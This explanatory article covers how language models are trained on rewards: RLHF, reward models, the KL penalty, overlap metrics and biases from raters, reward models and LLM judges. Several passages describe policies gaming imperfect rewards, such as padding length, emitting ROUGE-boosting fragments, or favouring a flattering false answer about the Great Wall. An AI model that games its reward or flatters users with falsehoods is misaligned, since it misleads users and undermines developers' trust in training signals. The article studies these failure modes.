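# Why Generated Text Is Hard to Train with Rewards: Linguistic Nuance, Bias and Coherence

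## How a language model is trained on rewards

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is after a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to continue a prompt with an answer. Part of this training uses rewards. The model writes a response, the response receives a score, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a second model trained on people's judgements. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became famous in 2022, when OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT. Training with rewards is harder for written language than for video games because no formula defines good writing, a small change of wording can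 change the meaning, and the people who judge the text have their own biases.

### Writing one token at a time

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first and longest phase of training, engineers run the model over enormous quantities of text, most of it from the web. At each position, they adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. To generate text, a computer repeatedly draws a token from the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, expresses the probability of a passage as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the tokens before it. For example, a passage of ten tokens with a probability of one half each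 has a probability of about one in a thousand.

A language model trained only to predict web text may continue a question rather than answer it as an assistant would. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may follow with questions about Germany and Italy because lists of such questions are common on the web.

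In reward training, "policy" is another name for the language model. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Here the situation is a prompt, x, the action is a complete response, y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y in reply to x.

Suppose a user writes: "I think the Great Wall can be seen from the Moon; write a paragraph on it for our school newsletter." The belief is false. Answer A corrects it: "The Great Wall of China is thousands of kilometres long but only a few metres wide, so nobody could pick it out from the Moon. That story is a myth." Answer B repeats it: "What a fantastic topic! Did you know that the Great Wall of China is so enormous that astronauts can see it all the way from the Moon? Built over many centuries by countless workers, this breathtaking wonder winds across mountains, deserts and grasslands,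 and it reminds us all how much people can achieve when they work together!" Only Answer A is true, but Answer B is warmer, about twice as long, and sounds more like a school newsletter. A policy gives each answer some probability, and reward training shifts those probabilities.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

The standard method has three steps. The paper usually cited for it is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors.

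The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict those responses token by token, as it had earlier predicted web pages. For the newsletter request, a contractor would have had to write the paragraph.

In the second step, people judge text instead of writing it. The fine-tuned model produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses yields six preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with a record of which the rater preferred), and a ranking of nine yields 36. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, attributes much of the method's success to people finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Asking for comparisons also avoids a problem that Ziegler and colleagues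 found in early trials, where people struggled to give consistent, finely graded scores. But a preference pair holds only relative information, so both responses may be wrong. The rater also cannot ask for a third response that combines the accuracy of one with the liveliness of the other.

From these pairs the team trained a reward model. They took a copy of the fine-tuned language model, removed the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead: r(x, y), the reward for response y to prompt x. What ties this number to the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

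P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a rater picks A over B. The sigmoid function converts any difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives answer A a 2 and answer B a 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response's reward would not change the predictions.

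Training the reward model means adjusting its parameters until its predictions fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the algorithm computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. With the rewards above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, which also produces a larger correction. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the difference in reward settles near 1. If 73 in 100 choose B, perhaps because it is cheerful and reads like a newsletter, the difference settles near −1 and the false paragraph gets the higher score, because the fitting procedure has no information about which answer is better except the raters' choices.

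The third step, policy training, uses prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) but no further human judgements. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation slightly changes the policy's parameters. This makes the response's tokens more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. The reward model gives one score to the whole response, regardless of its length.

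The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This is strong evidence that the procedure moves a model towards the judgements it was fitted to, but weaker evidence that it improves quality more broadly. Ouyang and colleagues themselves described the result as alignment to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

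### The penalty for drifting away

A policy trained on reward alone goes wrong. The reward model has seen only a limited range of text, and outside that range its scores are guesses, some of them far too high. So developers subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model, the model as it stood before reward training. The policy that training aims for is the one that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ πref)

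The average is taken over the prompts and the responses that the policy generates to them. πref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to response y. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x) / πref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on text that the reference model would rarely generate. The KL coefficient, β, sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of divergence. If the policy has become twice as likely as the reference model to generate some response, the logarithm is 0.69, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.069 points of reward.

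For written language, the penalty guards against errors in the reward model and also preserves qualities that the reward does not measure. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue excerpts from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They asked raters to judge only style, and relied on the KL term to keep the continuations coherent and on topic by holding the policy close to the original model, which already wrote passable prose. When they let the policy move further from that model, its reward rose but its text became less natural.

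The maximisation has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

new probability of y = πref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is the sum of πref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Since Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, the new probability is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β). Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives, for each prompt, β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this solution. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals this solution, so the objective is highest there.

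The newsletter request shows how strongly the solution depends on β. The rewards are 2 for answer A and 1 for answer B, as before. Suppose the reference model writes B three times as often as A. The solution multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by exp(1/β).

| β | Factor on the odds of A against B | Share of A among the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| reference model | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 48% |
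| 0.5 | 7.4 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

The raters in this example prefer A only moderately, 73 to 27, but with a small β the policy writes A almost every time. If the rewards were reversed, it would write B almost every time. A modest bias in the ratings can therefore become a large one in the output. As β goes to zero, all the probability falls on the response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and show that it is unavoidable when training maximises reward alone. They interpret training with the penalty as updating on evidence, in which the reference model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward supplies the evidence that revises them. A response to which the reference model gives zero probability will therefore still have zero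 probability after training, however good it is.

Nobody computes the solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Policy training uses sampled texts to move the model toward the solution, and may stop far from it.

### Choosing among drafts, and training without a reward model

A reward model can also improve output without any change to the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the reference model writes something like answer A a quarter of the time, and the reward model always scores such answers above the others, then four responses include at least one of them 68% of the time, and sixteen responses 99% of the time. Every request takes more computation, because the system generates N responses and discards all but one. Lambert notes that best-of-N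 usually departs much less from the reference model, measured in KL, than reinforcement learning does, and researchers often use it as a baseline partly for that reason. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring responses, which is called rejection sampling.

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation from the exact solution above. The method trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

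### Why a board game is easier

The rules of chess define winning, so a programmer can write the reward in a few lines (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). A computer can then play millions of games against itself and score every one correctly, however ugly or unfamiliar the checkmate. Lambert observes that most of the prominent successes of reinforcement learning before ChatGPT had this kind of target, and contrasts them with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. No rule determines which poem is better, whereas the question of who is president has a right answer.

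Only part of an answer to the newsletter request could be checked automatically. Whether anyone can see the wall from the Moon is a matter of fact, so an automatic check could in principle mark answer B down for getting it wrong. People have to judge whether the paragraph suits its young readers, corrects the user tactfully and is a sensible length, so the score for those qualities has to come from a model of their judgements. If a policy finds a new way to get a high score from such a model, it may only have found a mistake in the model.

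Companies now use both kinds of score, often in the same training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, combined them in the final stage of training its R1 model, using verifiable rewards (scores from an automatic check of correctness) for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests. The kind of score also affects how tightly developers constrain the policy. According to Lambert, many teams that train models on mathematics and code have dropped the KL penalty, partly because a checked answer is harder to exploit than a reward model's score, but most implementations of RLHF still keep it.

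## Choosing what to score, and the shades of meaning each score misses

Answers A and B to the newsletter request differ in accuracy, length and warmth, so a higher score for one does not show which difference caused it. Linguists isolate a single difference with a minimal pair, two expressions that are alike in all but one respect. Minimal pairs also give a working definition of linguistic nuance as a difference in meaning, or in fitness for a purpose, that depends on a small change of wording or on context. The Great Wall paragraph contains at least five kinds of nuance.

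| Kind | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The wall can be seen from the Moon. | The wall cannot be seen from the Moon. |
| Hedging | The wall is visible from the Moon. | The wall is said to be visible from the Moon. |
| Implication | "You can see it from a plane", in reply to "Can you see it from the air?" | "You can see it from a plane", in reply to "Can you see it from the Moon?" |
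| Irony | Of course, and astronauts can make out the cities too. | Of course, and astronauts can read the number plates too. |
| Register | Sorry, folks, it's a myth! | The claim is a common misconception. |

Negation reverses the truth of the sentence. Hedging is subtler, because "is said to be visible" is true (people do say it), but a child who reads it may still come away believing the myth. In the implication pair, the same reply means yes to one question and no to the other, so it can't be interpreted without the question. The remark about number plates looks like agreement but means the opposite. The two register sentences make the same point, and the choice between them depends on whether the paragraph is for a newsletter or an encyclopedia.

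Developers can take a reward from word overlap with a reference text, from a reward model, from a language model acting as a judge, or from an automatic check of correctness. Each is sensitive to some differences in meaning and misses others.

### Word overlap with a reference text

The easiest score to obtain requires no human judgement of the new text. Somebody writes a reference answer, and a program counts the words that the generated answer shares with it. The two best-known measures are BLEU, which IBM researchers designed for machine translation in 2002, and ROUGE, a family of measures introduced in 2004 for summaries.

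Suppose the reference is "The Great Wall cannot be seen from the Moon" and the candidate is "The Great Wall can be seen from the Moon". Each has nine words. ROUGE-L, a common version of ROUGE, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that series has eight words. The score is the harmonic mean of the fractions of the two texts that the series covers. Both fractions are 8/9, so the score is 0.89. BLEU counts runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words and calculates, for each length, the fraction of the candidate's runs that also occur in the reference. These fractions are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6, and their geometric mean is 0.60. BLEU also lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference, but these two sentences are the same length, so the score stays at 0.60.

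| Candidate | True? | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Wall can be seen from the Moon. | No | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Nobody standing on the Moon could pick out the Great Wall. | Yes | 0.30 | 0 |

The false sentence scores much higher on both measures. The true one gets a BLEU of zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. Both measures also handle hedging poorly. Inserting "said to be" into "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" lowers its ROUGE-L against the original from 1 to 0.84, as would inserting almost any other three words. Neither measure uses the prompt, so both miss implication, and they miss irony because they match words without regard to what the writer means. They reward the right register only if the reference uses the same phrases. They do capture subject matter, such as names, places and technical terms, which makes them adequate for comparing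 whole systems over thousands of texts.

They work much less well as a training target. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They first trained it to predict human-written summaries word by word, then used ROUGE-L as a reward. The network wrote two summaries of each article, one by sampling and one by taking the most probable word each time, and the algorithm made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher. A third version combined the reward with continued word prediction. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

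| Training | ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training with the reward raised the overlap score but made the prose much worse. One article concerned Jenson Button, a Formula One driver who failed to start a race in Bahrain. The reward-trained network credited Button with a result that belonged to Lewis Hamilton, and its summary ended in fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps" and a bare "And". This summary had a ROUGE-1 of 50, against 42 and 44 for the more readable versions. Fragments can raise the score because each one may add a matching word, and ROUGE-1 counts matches whether or not the words form a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum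 length and often stopped abruptly.

The combined training worked because word prediction kept the network's output close to normal prose, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. The overlap reward then did some good, and people rated these summaries highest on both questions. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) added a reward for entailment, meaning that one text follows logically from another. This reward targets errors like a lost "not", and the combined rewards did better than ROUGE alone. The entailment score came from a trained model instead of from counting words, which was the direction the field was taking.

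### What a reward model notices

A reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input, so its design doesn't rule out any of the five distinctions. Whether it makes them depends on the language model developers build it from and the preference pairs they train it on.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows how little a reward model's score can change when the meaning of an answer changes. A correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat, the imaginary cat that is both alive and dead until somebody looks, illustrates quantum superposition. One reward model gave this answer 4.48. When "superposition" was changed to "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, the score was 4.47. With the same error and an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it was 4.66. Under the exact solution from the previous section, with β at 0.1, training on these scores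 would raise the policy's odds of writing the right word instead of the wrong one by only about 10%, but its odds of writing the longer wrong answer instead of the right one would grow sixfold.

RM-Bench turns this example into a test with 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. For the knowledge questions, the team had the language model GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. Each answer, right or wrong, comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The reward model passes a comparison if it scores the right answer above the wrong one. In "Normal" comparisons the styles match, in "Easy" ones the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in "Hard" ones the wrong answer does. Random guessing would pass 50% of each type.

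Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best averaged 70% overall but only 46.6% on Hard comparisons, where 13 of the top 20 scored below 50%. A model that scores below chance on these comparisons is reacting to style more than to content. This bias can also favour plain text over elaborate text, as in one top-20 model that scored 57.5% on Easy comparisons and 69.4% on Hard ones.

Developers have since made large gains on this test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs filtered jointly by people and language models. An experimental version was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

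| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, experimental version | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

Size alone does not explain the improvement, because the 2024 model in the first row and the 2025 model in the fourth both have eight billion parameters. Better pairs seem to matter more, since a reward model can hardly learn to mark down errors that the annotators missed. In one Skywork experiment, pairs that annotators had checked from the text alone raised the reward model's average over several benchmarks by 0.4 points, while pairs they had checked with search engines, language models and written guidance raised it by 3.2.

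Reward models look less capable on a harder test, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which gives them one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model picked the right answer 85% of the time when the wrong answers contained factual errors, some of them deliberately subtle, and 98% of the time when the wrong answers had drifted off the question. But it scored only 66% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and its experimental version only 68%. Whether an answer follows such an instruction depends on small details of wording, while drifting off the question changes much of the text.

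As well as reacting to small changes in meaning, a score should ignore changes that preserve the meaning, such as replacing "cannot be seen" with "is not visible". *reWordBench* (2025) rewrites the inputs of existing tests in ways that should not affect which response is better. On the rewritten inputs, the accuracy of leading reward models fell substantially, in some cases to well below chance. Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores also made them steadier under other kinds of rewriting. Policies trained with these models produced better text in up to 59% of comparisons.

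Research on negation gives another reason for caution, although it tests models that answer questions, not models that score answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares short prompts with their negated forms. Llama-3.1, which several of the reward models above are built on, was right on 95.5% of the positive prompts and 54.6% of the negated ones. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) shows that newer chat models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, also have trouble. When the researchers negated prompts that the models had answered correctly, the models changed their answer in only 29% to 63% of cases. A model that fails in this way might complete both "The Moon orbits the" and "The Moon does not orbit the" with "Earth". Training on preference pairs may repair the weakness in a reward model, but a developer who relies on one to tell "can" from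 "cannot" should test it on that pair directly.

Implication and irony are harder to assess because neither RM-Bench nor RewardBench 2 has a category for them. Suitable questions do exist, such as one from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026) in which you ask Betsy how your friend Alex's performance at a talent show went, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." The reader has to choose what Betsy meant, and the expected answer is that the performance was dull. A developer could test a reward model by writing two continuations of the conversation, one that recognizes the criticism and one that takes Betsy literally, and comparing their scores.

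### Hedging

Writers hedge to show that they might be wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that did so well on RM-Bench. They took questions from four collections covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, and scored right and wrong answers in two forms. The direct form was "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged form began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

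A reward model that is capable of answering the questions should, they argue, rank the four combinations like this:

right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

The order favors hedging only on wrong answers, where a warning reduces the harm. A needless hedge may make a right answer worse. All five reward models broke the last part of the order by scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one also fell, by 22.6% on average. In the Great Wall example, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is no" can score lower than "The answer is yes."

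A small calculation shows why the order of the two wrong answers matters. Suppose the policy has a probability p of being right, and the four combinations score 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in the order above. A direct answer scores 3p on average, and a hedged answer scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The policy therefore gains by hedging whenever p is below one half. If the points for the two wrong answers are swapped, so that the direct one scores 1 and the hedged one 0, a direct answer averages 1 + 2p and a hedged one 2p. The direct answer is then a full point ahead whatever the value of p, so training would remove hedges even from wild guesses.

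The experiment tested only one stock phrase, placed in front of short answers with a known solution. Fein and colleagues did not test hedges such as "is said to be visible", which attribute a claim to other people instead of admitting doubt. They found that removing a single direction from a reward model's internal state reduces the bias, which suggests that the models respond to hedging as a fairly simple surface feature.

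Confidence can also appear as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a prompt that explained a confidence scale from 0 to 10, then added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to responses from an existing benchmark. When two copies of a response differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the response was good or bad. When the worse response had a high number and the better one had a low number, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the numbers.

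Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One gives the reward model further training on pairs of identical responses with different numbers, so that it learns to favour high confidence on responses that raters chose and low confidence on responses that they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score during policy training. A program deletes the confidence statement, obtains a reward r for the bare answer, and compares it with a running average of recent rewards, m. With the stated confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy receives

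r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

If the average is 1, an answer with a reward of 1.5 earns 1.9 if it states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.1 if it states 0.1. The effect reverses for an answer with a reward of 0.5, which earns 0.1 at the higher confidence and 0.9 at the lower.

Both remedies improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a Llama model was 0.173 after ordinary reward training, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the corrected score, and the model still answered as many questions correctly. The evidence that ordinary reward training causes the problem is mixed. Leng and colleagues report that it worsens calibration, but on these questions it narrowed the gap from 0.208 to 0.173. The gap grew to 0.222 when the training prompts asked for a confidence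 rating and the reward model was uncorrected. This pattern would be expected if the bias harms calibration mainly when the policy can state its confidence.

Neither remedy uses any independent information about what is true. To judge whether an answer is right, one relies on the raters' choice and the other on an above-average reward. If raters favour the cheerful paragraph about astronauts, both methods will train the policy to repeat the myth with more confidence.

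### A language model as judge, with or without a rubric

Instead of training a reward model, a developer can ask an existing language model to judge responses. The judge receives the prompt, one or more responses and some instructions, then writes a verdict that a program converts into a number. This method needs no preference pairs, and the instructions can mention any distinction that matters, including irony and register.

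LLM judges also mark hedged answers down. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on a task that should leave little room for this bias, marking a response right or wrong given the question and a reference answer. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of the correct responses that GPT-4 had written. After the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure", it accepted only 47.8%, although the facts in the responses had not changed. Adding expressions of certainty lowered the rate much less, to 90.1%. For the larger Llama-3-70B, hedging lowered the rate only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges based their verdicts on correctness and showed no such bias. Current judges may do better, since these models date from 2024 and the effect shrank with size. But the recent reward models that Fein and colleagues tested still mark hedges down.

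Both kinds of scorer have done worst on literary quality. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, from poems and stories to advertisements and eulogies. They removed texts with factual or grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that the remaining pairs differed in originality, style or emotional force. Four conventional reward models matched the human verdict about 53% of the time, and 14 language-model judges averaged 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict did better, averaging about 65%. The paper's headline figure of 81.8% for reward models of this type is the best model's result in English. Reasoning by itself does not seem to explain the improvement, since OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model, scored 48%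 in English.

The human verdicts in this test are uncertain. A pair qualified if two of three annotators agreed on the better text, so no scorer could be expected to reach 100%. Some of the large differences the paper reports between genres also rest on little data. Almost every accuracy for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that the category had only eleven pairs. But the judges' overall average, which comes from the full set, is barely above chance. *LitBench* (2025) found that reward models trained on readers' votes from Reddit beat untrained judges on creative writing. However, when one such model chose between newly generated stories, human readers disagreed with its choice 40% of the time.

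One response to unreliable judges is a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. A rubric for the newsletter paragraph might give 5 points for stating that nobody can see the wall from the Moon, 3 for a tone that suits a school newsletter and 2 for staying under 80 words. If the judge applies it correctly, answer A earns 7 points and answer B earns 5. Because the criteria and weights are explicit, a developer can see why an answer lost points, and can add a line about hedging or irony without collecting thousands of new comparisons. The choice of weights can change which answer wins. If tone were worth 6 points instead of 3, answer B would win by 8 to 7.

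Some evidence suggests that written criteria help. LMUnit, a judge from Contextual AI that scores text against such criteria, got 87% on factual errors in RewardBench 2, the highest score of any language-model judge among the top models that Malik and colleagues list. The standard Skywork model got 85%, and its experimental version got 88%. On precise instructions, however, LMUnit got 54%, while the standard Skywork model got 66%. The comparison is also an imperfect test of rubrics, because that version of LMUnit has 72 billion parameters and the standard Skywork model has eight billion.

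Even with a rubric, a judge still has to read the text correctly. A line such as "marks the irony" only helps if the judge can recognise irony. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classifies the errors that judges make when using rubrics on RewardBench 2, and one category covers errors that the rubric didn't cause. As an alternative to rubrics, it gives judges evaluation instructions developed on sample cases where the right choice is known. The earlier results from *Beyond Correctness* also suggest that telling judges what to look for is not enough. Its judges were told to choose on creativity, style and emotional resonance, the same qualities the annotators were rating, but they did little better than guessing. The annotators had a detailed rubric, but they also had eight hours of training, with 50 worked examples and discussion of their disagreements.

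### Automatic checks

Some requirements don't need a judge. A single line of code can check without error whether an answer contains the letter u, yet the best reward model in RewardBench 2 failed on a third of such instructions. Malik and colleagues used programs like this to decide which of the benchmark's answers were correct. Other verifiable rewards come from running code against tests or comparing a math solution with the known one.

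Such a check captures meaning only if the developer can reduce it to a fixed form. If the prompt asks for a last line containing only "yes" or "no", a program can separate "can" from "cannot" perfectly. This is much harder in free prose. A program that searches for "cannot be seen from the Moon" would reject answer A, which says that nobody could pick the wall out, and would accept "Ignore the people who tell you it cannot be seen from the Moon." Even in mathematics, Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand because extracting the final answer automatically is unreliable.

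Only the checked line affects the reward. Implication, irony and register go unscored, so the paragraph above a correct "no" could be ironic, pompous or unreadable. Hedging is also unscored, since an answer that is right with probability p earns p on average whether or not it expresses doubt. Unlike the reward models, the check does not penalize honest uncertainty, but it gives the policy no reason to express it either.

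## Collecting human comparisons: what raters favour in a text

Reward models learn from people's opinions of texts, and those opinions partly reflect preferences that have little to do with quality.

### The rating task

A rater usually reads a prompt or a whole conversation, sees two responses side by side, and marks the better one. Lambert describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties because it has an even number of points. Anthropic trained the reward model only on which response won, so the strength of the preference went unused.

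Instructions for raters range from a few lines to long documents that set priorities and cover difficult cases. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tried two kinds. They asked one group of crowdworkers to imagine they had sent the prompt and to score each response from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria seemed important. A second group marked yes or no for each error on a checklist, such as straying off topic or stating something false. This group could look up facts, and the instructions recommended Wikipedia and Google.

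Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 per pair for overall scores and £0.60 per pair for the error checklist, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than a minute and a half scoring a pair and less than three minutes checking one for errors, including the time to read the prompt, which could be a whole news article.

Raters don't need a shared scale to compare responses, but they do to score them, since one person's 4 may be another's 3. However, scores show when both responses are bad, and a developer can still turn them into preference pairs by matching a high-scoring response with a lower one. Hosking and colleagues combined the two methods by showing raters two responses together and asking them to score each, because earlier research had found that raters agreed most when scoring several outputs side by side.

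Scoring separate qualities shows why a response did well or badly. Hosking and colleagues compared the checklists with the overall scores for 900 texts and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. A rater who likes answer B's cheerful tone might therefore give it a good overall score despite its error, but would still have to record the error if the form asked about accuracy.

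The checklist costs twice as much, and raters do not judge each quality independently. As a test, the team sometimes showed raters a response that the model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but no less true, yet raters also marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction. Completing the checklist also influenced workers' overall scores, which tracked the errors more closely than the scores of workers who had never seen it. A developer who wants preferences to reflect accuracy might therefore ask raters about accuracy before asking for their preference.

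### How often raters agree

Raters do not always agree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better", but only 17 of the 29 marked "slightly better". These numbers are too small to establish the difference firmly, but they suggest that the strength of a preference is worth recording.

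Agreement between different people is in a similar range. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, whereas random choices between two options would match half the time. Unanimity is much rarer. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five chose the same label for about 25% of turns.

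Agreement between raters also depends on what they are asked. Hosking and colleagues measured it on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Raters scored 0.94 on whether a response refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes more effort to find.

High agreement between raters does not make their judgements correct. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of pairs, more often than people did. The models may have judged more carefully or had the same biases.

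### Noise and bias

Some disagreement among raters is noise, as when a rater misreads a sentence, clicks the wrong button, or picks at random between two responses that seem equal. Suppose 73% of careful raters would choose answer A, but a quarter of all ratings are coin flips. A's share falls to 67%, and the fitted difference in reward falls from 1 to about 0.7, but A still wins. With only ten ratings, A could lose by chance, but random error shrinks as the number of ratings grows. Near an even split, the typical random error in a share is 5 percentage points with 100 ratings and half a point with 10,000.

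Bias pushes ratings in one direction. Suppose four in ten raters always choose the longer response, B, and the rest choose A 73% of the time. A is then chosen in 44% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score B higher. Collecting another 10,000 ratings from similar people would only measure the 44% more precisely.

Some disagreement is neither noise nor bias, because people with different dialects or opinions can have good reasons to prefer different texts.

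### Length and formatting

Length is the easiest bias to look for, since a program can count tokens. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on each of three datasets of preference pairs, then trained a policy against each reward model. Only the WebGPT preferences came from people hired to compare answers.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after reward training |
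|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human comparisons | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 |
| Stack | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 |

The correlation is calculated across eight responses to the same prompt, and a value of 1 would mean that reward rises in a straight line with length. In WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only a little more often than chance, but the reward model trained on their choices depended heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues explain this by tracking the reward model's confidence on each pair during training. It learned little from most pairs. Most of the pairs it predicted confidently were ones the longer response had won, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs the shorter response had won.

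The policy's gains came mainly from writing longer responses. When the researchers compared WebGPT responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses for approaching a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary reward training. The judges may have favoured length, although picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of the time.

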